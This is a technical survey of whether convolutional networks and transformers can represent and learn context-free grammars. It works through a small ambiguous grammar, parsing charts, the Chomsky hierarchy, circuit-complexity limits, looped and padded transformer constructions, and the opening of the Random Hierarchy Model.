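# Do convolutional networks and transformers learn context-free structure from data?

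## Grammars, parse trees and the two kinds of network

A context-free grammar (CFG) is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a string of symbols, regardless of what is around that symbol. Linguists use such grammars to describe sentences, and computer scientists use them to define programming languages and arithmetic notation. Applying the rules repeatedly produces a string with a tree structure, in which phrases nest inside phrases or brackets inside brackets. A learner who is given only examples sees the strings but not the trees, so the tree structure has to come either from regularities in the strings or from the way the learner is built.

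Linguists disputed whether grammar can be learned from examples long before anyone trained a large neural network. Noam Chomsky (1980) questioned whether examples alone could suffice, and his "poverty of the stimulus" argument led to the proposal that grammar is innate. The distributional school answered that the statistics of the input are enough. Large language models are evidence for the second view, since they acquire a good deal of syntax from text. But *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) points out that this success leaves open which correlations in the text the models exploit and how much data they need. Researchers therefore train networks on strings from small artificial grammars, where they know the trees exactly. Many of these studies use recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at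 a time. Others compare convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring symbols through a small sliding filter, with transformers, in which every position can draw on every other.

### One string, two trees

*Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a context-free grammar (CFG). A CFG has a finite set of hidden symbols (nonterminals), a finite alphabet of tokens (terminals), a start symbol $S$, and a finite set of rules $A \to \alpha$, where $A$ is a single hidden symbol and $\alpha$ is any string of hidden symbols and tokens. A derivation starts from $S$ and applies rules until only tokens remain. The language of the grammar is the set of token strings that can be derived this way.

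A very small grammar is enough to show most of the difficulties:

$$S \to 1, \quad S \to 2, \qquad 1 \to PQ, \quad 2 \to RU,$$
$$P \to ab, \quad Q \to cde, \quad R \to abc, \quad U \to de.$$

The start symbol turns into one of two root symbols, 1 or 2, which serve as class labels. Suppose it turns into 1. Then 1 becomes $PQ$, $P$ becomes $ab$, $Q$ becomes $cde$, and the result is the string $abcde$. The parse tree records these steps, with 1 at the top, $P$ and $Q$ below it and the five tokens at the bottom. The span of a hidden symbol is the adjacent tokens it produces, so $P$ spans positions 1 to 2 and $Q$ spans positions 3 to 5. If the start symbol turns into 2 instead, 2 becomes $RU$, $R$ becomes $abc$, $U$ becomes $de$, and the result is again $abcde$.

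The same five tokens thus split as 2-3 under root 1 and as 3-2 under root 2. When a whole sentence fits more than one root symbol, as here, the ambiguity is called global. In root classification, a learner has to name the root from the tokens alone. For this sentence it can only guess, however much data it has trained on.

Without the rule $2 \to RU$, the global ambiguity disappears, because only root 1 can produce $abcde$. A local ambiguity remains: $ab$ still fits $P$ and $abc$ still fits $R$, while $de$ fits $U$ and is also the end of $Q$. A parser that works upwards from the tokens will propose all four hidden symbols and can reject $R$ and $U$ only at the next level, where no rule joins them. Parley and colleagues call such candidates spurious. English also has local ambiguity. In a sentence that begins "The complex houses", the last word may be a plural noun or a verb, and the reader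 needs the rest of the sentence to tell which.

The ambiguity arises because some rules produce two children and others three, which leaves the boundaries between units uncertain. Once the boundaries are known, each unit has exactly one possible parent, because the right-hand sides $ab$, $cde$, $abc$ and $de$ are all different. If every rule produced two children, a boundary would fall after every second token, and the tree would be fully determined as long as no two parents shared a right-hand side. The Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial grammars with random rules, has a fixed tree shape like this.

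In formal language theory, a string is ambiguous if it has more than one parse tree. If the grammar had $1 \to RU$ instead of $2 \to RU$, $abcde$ would have two trees but only one possible label. It would then be ambiguous by this definition but not globally ambiguous, which is the sense that matters for root classification.

### Filling in the chart

A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) assigns a probability to every rule, and the probabilities of the rules for any one symbol add up to 1. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules. The grammar defines a distribution over strings, from which an experimenter can draw training data.

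We can make the example probabilistic by giving each root symbol and each lower symbol two rules, one with two children and one with three, each with probability 1/2. The rules already listed supply half of these. We choose the missing lower rules so that their right-hand sides do not occur in $abcde$. The missing root rules need no such restriction because each has three hidden symbols as children, which produce at least six tokens, and the string has only five.

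The inside algorithm, which James Baker published in 1979, computes for every span and every hidden symbol the probability that the symbol produces exactly the tokens of that span. It works from the bottom up and stores its results in a chart. Write $M_{i,\lambda}[z]$ for the entry that belongs to symbol $z$ and to the span that starts at position $i$ and has length $\lambda$. For rules with two children,

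$$M_{i,\lambda}[z] = \sum_{q} \sum_{x,y} p(z \to xy)\; M_{i,q}[x]\; M_{i+q,\,\lambda-q}[y].$$

In words, the parser tries every place $q$ at which the span could split and every pair of symbols $x, y$ that could fill the two parts. For each combination, it multiplies the probability of the rule by the two entries already in the chart, and then it adds up the results. Rules with three children contribute a similar term with two split points. The sum over $q$ is needed because, as Jerad and colleagues note, knowing that some rule covers a span does not determine where the span splits.

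For $abcde$ the chart starts with a 1 for each token in its own position. The entries above that level are as follows.

| Span | Tokens | Symbol | Computation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | ab | P | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4–5 | de | U | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1–3 | abc | R | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3–5 | cde | Q | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1–5 | abcde | 1 | 1/2 × P(1–2) × Q(3–5) | 1/8 |
| 1–5 | abcde | 2 | 1/2 × R(1–3) × U(4–5) | 1/8 |

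The substrings $bc$, $cd$ and $bcd$ fit no rule, so their entries are zero. Only adjacent spans can combine. $P$ and $U$ leave a gap at the token $c$, and $R$ and $Q$ overlap there, so neither pair could form a complete sentence even if the grammar had a rule for it.

Each root yields the string with probability 1/8. The best possible classifier multiplies each root's probability of yielding the string by that root's prior probability and picks the larger product. With equal priors the products tie, so the remaining uncertainty about the label is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. This is also the lowest expected cross-entropy loss any classifier can achieve on this sentence (cross-entropy is the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label). So a network whose loss levels off above zero may still have learned everything there is to learn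 about an ambiguous grammar.

Without the rule $2 \to RU$, the entry for root 2 drops to zero and root 1 alone has the highest value, although the chart entries for $R$ and $U$ are still 1/2 each.

With addition replaced by "or" and multiplication by "and", the same procedure determines whether a symbol can produce a span. This is the CYK algorithm, which John Cocke, Daniel Younger and Tadao Kasami developed in the 1960s. CYK is enough to find the label when each sentence fits only one root, but not when several roots fit with different probabilities. If $2 \to RU$ had probability 1/4, root 2 would yield the string with probability 1/16. The inside algorithm would then give root 1 a two-to-one advantage, while CYK would show only that both roots are possible.

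For a string of length $d$, the work of filling the chart grows roughly as $d^3$ with binary rules and as $d^4$ with ternary ones, while the number of possible trees can grow exponentially with $d$. The parser saves work by computing the entry for $ab$ once and using it in every larger tree that contains it.

### Memory and the Chomsky hierarchy

Context-free grammars occupy one level of a classification that Chomsky began in 1956. Each level allows freer rules than the one below, and a machine that recognises the languages of that level needs a more capable memory. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, lay out the correspondence in this way:

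| Level | Shape of the rules | Memory the machine needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | $A \to a$ or $A \to aB$ | a fixed number of states | some 0s, then some 1s |
| Context-free | $A \to \alpha$ | states and an unbounded stack | palindromes |
| Context-sensitive | $\alpha A \beta \to \alpha\gamma\beta$ | states and a bounded tape | a word followed by its copy |
| Recursively enumerable | $\gamma \to \alpha$ | states and an unbounded tape | descriptions of programs that halt |

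A stack gives access only to the item added last. The language of strings with $n$ copies of $a$ followed by $n$ copies of $b$ shows why the context-free level needs one. A machine with a fixed number of states must end up in the same state after some two different counts of $a$. From then on it treats the two cases alike, so if it accepts the right number of $b$s for one count, it also accepts that number for the other. A machine with a stack can avoid this by pushing one item for each $a$, popping one for each $b$, and checking that the stack is empty at the end. The adjectives in "the adorable, friendly, young monkey", an example from *One model for the learning of language*, don't need a stack, because a single state that loops back on itself can generate them.

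The argument requires that $n$ have no upper limit, so it doesn't apply to the many artificial grammars in this field that have a fixed depth $L$. A grammar with finitely many rules and a bounded number of levels has only finitely many trees, and therefore generates finitely many strings. *Parsing Non-Recursive Context-Free Grammars* (Nederhof and Satta, 2002) describes non-recursive grammars, in which no symbol can lead back to itself, as exactly those that generate finite languages. Every finite language is regular, because a finite-state machine can have one path of states for each string. The example grammar has two rules per symbol and 12 derivations for each root, so it generates at most 24 strings and its language is formally regular, the lowest level of the hierarchy.

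That classification is correct but not very informative. Consider a grammar of depth five in which every symbol has two rules, every rule has two children, and no string has more than one tree. Expanding a single root symbol into a string takes 31 choices between two rules, so that symbol can produce $2^{31}$, more than two billion, different strings. A list of all these strings is a finite-state description, but the tree description needs only two rules for each symbol.

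Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, quantify the same gap for a related language, which consists of well-nested brackets of several kinds with a limit on how many may be open at once. This language is infinite, since a string can keep opening and closing shallow brackets, but it too is regular. Each state of the machine is a possible stack of open brackets, so with two kinds of bracket and at most three open, there are 15 states. With 100,000 kinds and the same limit, a network that uses one unit for each state would need about $10^{15}$ units. Hewitt and colleagues construct a recurrent network that encodes the stack itself and needs 150. Whether a language is regular is therefore a poor guide to whether a learner gains by finding its tree.

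Theorists have reasonable grounds for studying unbounded strings. In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) observe that a fixed maximum length makes every language finite, which removes many useful distinctions between languages, and that some limits proved for unbounded strings also appear at modest lengths. Their example is parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A machine with two states can do it, but there are theoretical reasons to think that transformers cannot, and in experiments they failed to learn it on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. Parity is a regular language, the lowest level of the hierarchy, so the example also counts against reading the hierarchy as a scale of difficulty for neural networks.

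### Convolution

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, by gradient descent, to reduce the error on a set of examples. The network first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a series of layers. Convolutional networks and transformers differ in how a layer combines vectors from different positions.

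A one-dimensional convolution takes a small window of positions and computes a weighted sum of the vectors inside it. With input vectors $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and a filter of width $w$, the output at step $n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ is

$$h_n = \phi\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{w-1} F_j\, x_{1 + nt + jr}\Big),$$

where the matrices $F_j$ are the weights of the filter and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that sets negative numbers to zero. The stride $t$ is the distance the window moves between one output and the next. The dilation $r$ is the spacing between the inputs inside the window. At $r = 1$ the inputs are neighbours. A filter of width 2 with $r = 2$ skips one token each time, and on $abcde$ it combines $a$ with $c$, then $b$ with $d$, then $c$ with $e$.

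Parley and colleagues use a convolutional network with filters of width 4 and stride 2, chosen so that every pair and every triple of neighbouring tokens falls inside some window. On $abcde$, with blanks added at the end, the first window covers $abcd$, which contains $ab$ and $abc$. The second covers $cde$ and a blank, so it contains $de$ and $cde$. The first layer can therefore detect all four lower symbols, including the spurious ones, but it cannot choose between the two trees. A higher layer has to pair $P$ with $Q$ and $R$ with $U$.

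The receptive field of a unit is the set of input tokens that can affect it. With width 4 and stride 2 throughout, units in successive layers have receptive fields of 4, 10, 22 and 46 tokens. Dilation also enlarges the receptive field. With three layers of width 2 and stride 1, units in the top layer have receptive fields of 4 tokens when $r = 1$ in every layer, but 8 when $r$ is 1, 2 and 4. The designer normally fixes these gaps in advance, without regard to any grammar, but Parley and colleagues also built a network whose gaps follow the splits in the parsing chart.

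The formula contains the same $F_j$ for every value of $n$, which is called weight sharing. A filter that has learned to detect $ab$ at the start of a string detects it just as well further on, which is useful when phrases of varying length shift their neighbours to new positions. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, treat locality and weight sharing as separate properties. A network can have local windows whose weights differ from place to place, so it is possible to test which property accounts for a network's performance.

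### The encoder-only transformer

A transformer layer has no window. From the vector at each position it computes three new vectors, known as the query, the key and the value. For positions $i$ and $j$ the layer takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ and scales it to give a score $s_{ij}$. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and averages the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\text{value}_j.$$

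In self-attention, if the scores from position 2 of $abcde$ are 2 for the first token and 0 for the other four, the first token gets a weight of about 0.65 and each of the others about 0.09. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, and then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately.

One attention layer can carry information from $a$ to $e$ directly, whereas in the convolutional network above, no unit depends on both tokens until the second layer. But the attention formula does not refer to order. If the input vectors held only the identity of the tokens, the layer would receive $abcde$ and $edcba$ as the same collection of five items. The transformer therefore adds to each token's vector a position embedding, a second vector that depends only on the token's position. Some designs compute it from sine and cosine functions of the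 position; others learn a separate vector for every position during training.

A transformer also shares weights in one sense, because it applies the same query, key and value matrices at every position, but it benefits less from the sharing. Each weight in a convolutional filter is tied by design to a relative offset, such as "the next token", wherever the filter is applied. A transformer with learned position embeddings has to learn from data that position 2 follows position 1 in the same way that position 8 follows position 7.

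In an encoder-only transformer, every position can attend to all others, before and after it. The decoders in text-generating models hide later tokens from each position, because their task is to predict those tokens. Encoders usually classify a whole string using a dummy token, written [CLS], placed in front of it. Over the layers, the token's vector collects information from the rest of the string by attention, and a final linear layer computes the label from that vector alone. In the example, the [CLS] vector would have to record that $P$ and $Q$ together fill the string, that $R$ and $U$ do, or both.

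### Representing, learning and extending

Whether a network "can parse" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for another.

The weakest is representation, meaning that some setting of the weights gives the right answers. Strobl and colleagues call this expressivity and regard it as a prerequisite for learning. Researchers usually prove results about it by constructing such weights by hand or by showing that none exist. For strings of unbounded length, Jerad and colleagues note that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot recognise all context-free languages if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds. They prove that a transformer can recognise them all if its layers repeat more often as the string grows and it has enough blank symbols as extra working space. The example grammar has only 24 strings, so any network of reasonable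 size can represent it by storing the table.

Gradient descent does not search all possible weights, so it may miss a solution that the architecture can express, as Delétang and colleagues stress. The sample may also contain too little information to identify the grammar. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) observes that work on expressivity often overlooks both problems. The relevant measure is sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs, written $P^*$ in the literature (unrelated to the hidden symbol $P$). A learner that stores strings in a table must have seen nearly all of them, which is feasible for 24 strings but not for two billion. Parley and colleagues argue that on grammars of this kind, only a learner that rebuilds the hidden tree can succeed with a number of examples that grows polynomially with sentence length. If they are right, good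 root classification from a modest sample is itself evidence of parsing, even though the training labels contain no trees.

Neither guarantees length generalisation, which is correct performance on strings longer than any in training. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, proved that a two-layer transformer can generate brackets of bounded depth. In their experiments, transformers with learned or sine-and-cosine position embeddings still did badly on strings longer than those in training. Accuracy on much longer strings was nearly perfect when they kept the same language and attention mechanism but replaced the embedding with a single number, the position divided by the length of the string.

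For grammars of fixed depth, it is not obvious what a "longer" string would be. Two levels of rules with two or three children produce at most nine tokens, so a string of twelve is outside the language. An experimenter can hold back some of the permitted lengths or add a level. But if each level has its own symbols and rules, as in the example, a new level adds rules that no training string has used, and no learner could be expected to have learned them. With brackets, the rule that puts one pair inside another is the same at every depth, so a learner that has found it has, in principle, what it needs to handle deeper nesting.

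## What each network can represent in principle

A stored table can handle any finite set of strings, so theorists ask whether one fixed set of weights can handle strings of every length, or how fast a network must grow as the strings get longer or the grammar gets deeper.

### One layer of filters

Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, studied a simple convolutional network with fixed weights. One layer applies its filters to every window of $2k+1$ neighbouring tokens. Max-pooling then keeps each filter's largest output across the string, and a final unit uses these maxima to accept or reject the string. Merrill lets all the weights grow without limit, which pushes each filter's output to 1 or −1 and makes the network behave like a discrete machine.

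Such a network can accept every strictly local language. A string belongs to a strictly local language if all its windows, including those at its marked beginning and end, are on a list of permitted windows. Merrill's construction has one filter for each of the $K$ forbidden windows, and each filter outputs 1 where its window matches and −1 elsewhere. The network takes each filter's maximum over the string, and the final unit adds up these maxima and reverses the sign. The result is $K$ if no forbidden window occurs and at most $K-2$ if any does, so a threshold between these values separates strings in the language from all others.

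A convolutional network with max pooling cannot recognize some very simple regular languages. One example is $a^*ba^*$, the set of strings with exactly one $b$ and any number of $a$s around it. If the network reads windows of three tokens, $aaabaaa$, which is in the language, contains the same windows as $aaabaaabaaa$, which is not: $aaa$, $aab$, $aba$ and $baa$. The two strings also begin and end the same way, so every filter has the same maximum on both, and the network must accept both or reject both. A wider window doesn't help, because the two $b$s can always be further apart than the window is wide. The argument holds for weights of any size.

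Max-pooling preserves which windows occur but not how often or in what order, so a network that relies on it also cannot recognize context-free languages that depend on counting. For example, the strings $aaaabbbb$ and $aaaabbbbb$ contain the same three-token windows, but only the first has equal numbers of $a$s and $b$s.

### How far local filters reach

More layers let a network combine windows. With filters of width $w$ that move one step at a time and have no gaps, each layer adds $w-1$ tokens to the receptive field, so $\ell$ layers reach $1 + \ell(w-1)$ tokens. The reach grows much faster if every layer has stride 2, or if the dilation starts at 1 and doubles from layer to layer. In both cases it is

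$$1 + (w-1)(2^{\ell}-1).$$

For filters of width 4, the number of layers needed to cover a whole string is as follows.

| String length | Stride 1, no dilation | Stride 2 or doubling dilation |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 15 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 333 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 333,333 | 19 |

A stride of 2 halves the number of vectors at each layer, while dilation can keep one vector for every position, which helps when a phrase may begin anywhere.

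No choice of strides and gaps can do fundamentally better than this. A unit takes input from $w$ units in the layer below, and each of those takes input from $w$ more, so a unit in layer $\ell$ can depend on at most $w^\ell$ tokens. For it to depend on all $n$ tokens, $\ell$ must be at least $\log n / \log w$. Global pooling avoids this bound but discards order. A fully connected final layer also avoids it, but has a separate weight for every position and so fits only one string length.

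Whether reach is enough depends on the grammar. If every rule has two children, filters of width 2 and stride 2 line up with the tree. Each layer replaces each pair of symbols with its parent, and after $L = \log_2 n$ layers only the root remains. If rules have two or three children, a symbol $\ell$ levels above the tokens can span anything from $2^\ell$ to $3^\ell$ tokens. The distance to the start of its right-hand neighbour varies by the same amount, so a filter with one fixed gap will often miss that neighbour.

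With enough layers, a convolutional network with local filters can solve a P-complete problem, which is among the hardest that a computer can solve in polynomial time. It can do this by simulating a trellis automaton, a row of cells in which each pair of neighbours determines one cell of the next, shorter row, until a single cell remains. *Representing a P-complete problem by small trellis automata* (Okhotin, 2009) gives a trellis automaton with 11 states that solves such a problem. The network can copy each step with one filter of width 2 for each of the 121 pairs of states, followed by a layer of width 1 that looks up the new state. The number of layers it needs is proportional to the length of the string.

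There is little theory about which languages convolutional networks with between one and $n$ layers can represent. Ackerman and Cybenko (2020), in *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages*, knew of no results on deep convolutional networks, though they guessed that extra layers would add little. There seems to be no later characterisation. Zhou (2018) proved in *Universality of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that these networks can approximate any continuous function, but the theorem doesn't address strings of unlimited length. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) is more closely related. It classifies languages by the logical operators needed to define them and tests attention restricted to windows of one, two or four positions. However, its test languages are all regular, and it studies attention rather than convolution.

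The few experiments give some support to the argument about depth. Delétang and colleagues found that a simple convolutional network performed mostly at chance, even on regular tasks. They contrast it with an earlier convolutional network that used more layers for longer strings and succeeded on one task.

### Fixed-depth transformers and threshold circuits

An attention layer has access to every token, so the receptive-field argument doesn't apply to transformers. Their limits come from how much a fixed number of layers can compute.

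*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports an early result by Michael Hahn, who concluded in 2020 that transformers with a constant number of layers and bounded weights cannot compute parity. With softmax attention, if no attention score is larger than $C$ in absolute value, no token among $n$ can receive a weight above $e^{2C}/n$. With $C = 2$ and 10,000 tokens, that is about 0.005. Changing one token therefore shifts the weighted average at any other position by an amount of order $1/n$, and a fixed stack of layers with bounded weights can't magnify the shift enough to matter. But changing one token always reverses the parity, so for long strings the network gives almost the same output to two strings with opposite labels. Hahn drew a similar conclusion about nested brackets, where changing one bracket can make a well-nested string invalid.

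The result depends on the bound on the weights. If attention scores can grow with the length of the string, attention can concentrate on one token regardless of how many others there are. Most later work allows this and also lets the network store numbers with about $\log N$ bits for a string of $N$ tokens, which is enough to count tokens and identify positions. Jerad and colleagues report that, under such assumptions, fixed-depth transformers can recognise well-nested brackets of any number of kinds, so nesting alone does not put a language beyond them.

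The remaining limit comes from circuit complexity, the study of how deep and large a circuit of logic gates must be to solve a problem. In all the relevant classes, the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length.

| Class | Depth | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{NC}^0$ | constant | AND, OR and NOT, each with a fixed number of inputs |
| $\mathsf{AC}^0$ | constant | AND and OR with any number of inputs |
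| $\mathsf{TC}^0$ | constant | also threshold gates, which test whether enough inputs are on |
| $\mathsf{NC}^1$ | order $\log N$ | AND, OR and NOT, each with a fixed number of inputs |

A fixed stack of purely local filters belongs in the first row because each output depends on a constant number of tokens. Fixed-depth transformers fall within $\mathsf{TC}^0$. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) proves that single convolutional layers do too, even when their filters can widen with the input. Stacking a constant number of these layers keeps the network in $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

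Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than $\mathsf{NC}^1$. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can recognise the regular languages that are as hard as anything in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. Every regular language is also context-free, so no fixed-depth transformer could recognise all context-free languages either. A more telling example is the set of Boolean formulas that evaluate to true, such as $((T \lor F) \land (T \lor T)) \land (F \lor T)$, which is context-free and equally hard. To recognise it, a network has to evaluate every subformula, however deeply nested.

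Padding and looping both give a transformer more room to compute. Padding appends blank symbols to the string, whose vectors serve as working memory. Looping applies the same block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer strings. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) proves that a polynomial amount of padding gives a fixed-depth transformer of logarithmic precision exactly the power of $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Padding alone therefore doesn't overcome the limit, but looping does if the standard belief is right, because with $\log N$ loops the depth of the equivalent threshold circuits also grows as $\log N$. These equivalences hold for ordinary softmax attention as well as for the idealised hard attention that many proofs use, in which only the highest-scoring positions count.

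### Parsing in a logarithmic number of rounds

Jerad and colleagues combine looping and padding to recognise every context-free language. They cut the parse tree into balanced pieces so that they need only order $\log N$ rounds. Filling the parsing chart one level at a time could take about 1,000 rounds for a string of 1,000 nested pairs of brackets, because its tree can be about 1,000 levels high.

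Their chart has the usual entries for a hidden symbol and a span, as well as entries with a gap. In the string $abcde$ from the example grammar, one such entry records that root 1 would produce the whole string if $Q$ produced the last three tokens. This holds because the grammar has the rule $1 \to PQ$ and $P$ produces $ab$. The parser can separately check whether $Q$ produces $cde$ at the same time.

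Entries with gaps allow a cut at any node of the tree, not only the root. Camille Jordan proved in 1869 that every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most half the original size. Isolating these pieces takes two rounds, so reducing the tree to single tokens takes about $2\log_2(2N)$ rounds. For 1,000 tokens, that is about 22 rounds, plus a constant.

Because the good cuts aren't known in advance, the parser tries every cut in parallel. A span has two endpoints, so there are about $N^2$ ordinary entries. An entry with a gap has four endpoints, so there are about $N^4$ of those. Each entry with a gap can be cut at about $N^2$ inner spans, giving about $N^6$ combinations in total. The transformer has a blank symbol for each entry and each combination.

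1. The opening layers compute, from the position of each blank symbol, which entry or combination it stands for. They also fill in the entries that a single token decides, and mark the rest as unknown.
2. In each loop, the symbol for a combination attends to its two parts and copies their current values. It becomes true if both are true.
3. In the same loop, the symbol for an entry attends to all its combinations and becomes true if any of them is true.
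4. After order $\log N$ loops, the end-of-string symbol attends to the entry for the start symbol over the whole string and reads off the answer.

Most of the padding is needed to handle ambiguity, since the network must keep every possible cut of every entry available. If the grammar is unambiguous, meaning that each string has at most one tree, $N^3$ blank symbols are enough. The parser then links each undecided entry to a part on which it depends, provided the other part is already confirmed. Because the grammar is unambiguous, at most one path of links joins any two entries. The links below an entry therefore form a tree, and order $\log N$ layers can check whether that tree contains a confirmed entry. The network must repeat this check order $\log N$ times, so it needs more depth in exchange for using less memory.

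| Context-free languages | Blank symbols | Loops | Blank symbols for $N = 50$, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $N^6$ | $\log N$ | 15.6 billion |
| Unambiguous | $N^3$ | $\log^2 N$ | 125,000 |
| Unambiguous, one hidden symbol per right-hand side | $N^2$ | $\log N$ | 2,500 |

Recognizing true Boolean formulas takes even fewer resources if each operator follows its arguments, as in $T\,F\,\lor$ (postfix notation). It requires $\log N$ loops and no padding, because each symbol can store the value of its own subformula.

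Nobody could run the general construction on strings of useful length, and the accompanying experiments are much smaller in scale. Jerad and colleagues trained transformers with 1.2 million parameters on a million strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The networks had two opening, two middle and two final layers. In the looped versions, the middle layers ran about $\log N$ times, and the padded version had only order $N$ blank symbols. The figures are the best accuracy, in per cent, over five training runs.

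| Language | Fixed depth | Looped | Looped and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ $a$s, then $n$ $b$s | 90 | 94 | 93 |
| Brackets, one kind | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Brackets, two kinds | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Palindromes | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| True formulas, usual notation | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| True formulas, postfix | 67 | 75 | 75 |

The largest gain is on postfix formulas, which in theory need loops but no padding. This fits the prediction, but the looped networks also performed more computation than the fixed ones, which may explain part of the gain. Moreover, 75 per cent is far below the perfect score that is possible with the construction.

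Researchers have also tested looped transformers in practice, with mixed results. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison between a 12-layer block applied twice and 24 separate layers. The looped model averaged higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but was worse at predicting text.

### Grammars of bounded depth

A transformer needs neither loops nor padding if nesting depth is limited. Yao and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that generates brackets of bounded depth, and a hard-attention network that recognises them with one more layer than the maximum depth. In both networks, the required vector size grows only with the logarithm of the number of bracket types. The first layer of the two-layer network computes the current depth from the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. The second layer attends to the most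 recent opening bracket at that depth, which the next closing bracket must match.

This does not automatically extend to all context-free languages. Ackerman and Cybenko cite a theorem by Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger that every context-free language can be obtained from well-nested brackets by imposing a regular constraint and then renaming or erasing symbols. But a parser has to reverse the erasure. Erasing the brackets from either $[ab][cde]$ or $[abc][de]$ leaves $abcde$, and counting its tokens doesn't reveal which symbols belong together.

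*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer that deals with the missing brackets by trying every possible tree shape. The transformer must predict the next token, giving almost no probability to tokens that cannot come next. For a grammar with $d$ levels of rules, it has $d$ attention blocks followed by $5d+7$ feed-forward layers. Each attention block has $c$ heads, where $c$ is the number of tree shapes. Each of these feed-forward layers has at most $4cBM^2$ neurons, where $B$ is the largest number of children and $M$ is the largest number of rules at any level.

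Each head handles one shape. The shape determines which positions hold a node's children, so the head can collect them by position alone. A feed-forward network then looks up the parent in a stored table of rules. Each block moves up one level of the tree for all shapes in parallel. The remaining layers work back down from the start symbol to find which tokens may follow.

The number of layers compares well with an earlier construction by Haoyu Zhao and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a transformer can carry out the inside algorithm and its top-down counterpart. Their network needs a number of layers proportional to the longest sentence, which can grow exponentially with $d$. The width is another matter. For a fixed tree shape, $c = 1$ and the network is small. If every node may have two or three children, the number of shapes follows the recurrence

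$$c_1 = 2, \qquad c_{d+1} = c_d^2 + c_d^3,$$

which gives 2, 12, 1,872 and about 6.6 billion shapes for depths one to four. At depth four, each block would thus need 6.6 billion attention heads to handle sentences of at most 81 tokens. Nandakumar and colleagues concede that their bound is not tight for real corpora.

The theorem also requires all rules for a given symbol to have the same number of children, and the example grammar violates this condition. Splitting each symbol into a two-child and a three-child version would satisfy it, but would turn each rule with three hidden symbols on its right-hand side into eight rules.

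The rapid growth in width comes from listing whole trees, which a transformer doesn't have to do. A string of 81 tokens has only 3,321 spans, and there are about 1.8 million ways in total to divide them into two or three parts. With blank symbols for these spans and divisions, a transformer could fill an ordinary chart in four rounds, one for each level of the grammar. It would use the method of Jerad and colleagues but leave out the entries with gaps.

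### Solutions that training may not find

None of these constructions shows that gradient descent would find similar weights. Nandakumar and colleagues point to trained transformers whose internal vectors encode hidden symbols, but they do not establish how training produces such a solution.

Limits proved for idealised networks do not always hold for trained ones. In Merrill's analysis, simple recurrent networks have a fixed number of states and so cannot count without limit. Yet when Merrill trained such networks on strings of $n$ $a$s, $n$ $b$s and a final $c$, with $n$ up to 1,000, they predicted strings with $n$ between 2,000 and 2,200 perfectly. They counted in a way that depended on small differences between hidden-unit values. With a little random noise in the hidden units, their overall accuracy fell to about 50 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent for an LSTM, a recurrent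 network with a separate memory cell that can serve as a counter.

Trained networks often fall short of what they could represent. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) reports tests of simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers on 18 languages from all levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. The only non-regular language the trained networks mastered was majority, the set of strings with more 1s than 0s. The transformers mastered fewer languages than the recurrent networks. They struggled with palindromes, although a fixed-depth transformer with hard attention and unlimited precision can recognise them.

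## How token statistics reveal a tree of fixed shape

Training can fail to find a solution that a network could represent, so a theory of learning has to start from what can be learned from the examples. This is only practical for grammars whose statistics are simple enough to calculate. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced a family of such grammars, the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM). They predicted how many labelled strings a deep network needs for root classification, then trained networks to test the prediction.

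### The Random Hierarchy Model

An RHM has $L$ levels of rules. The root symbol is one of $n_c$ class labels, and each level below it has its own vocabulary of $v$ symbols. The symbols at the lowest level are the tokens. Every symbol above the tokens has $m$ rules, each of which replaces it with an ordered tuple of $s$ symbols from the next level down. To generate a string, the experimenter draws a label at random and applies one of its $m$ rules, chosen with equal probability. The experimenter then expands each resulting symbol in the same way, for $L$ rounds in total. The tree always has the same shape, and the string has $d = s^L$ tokens.

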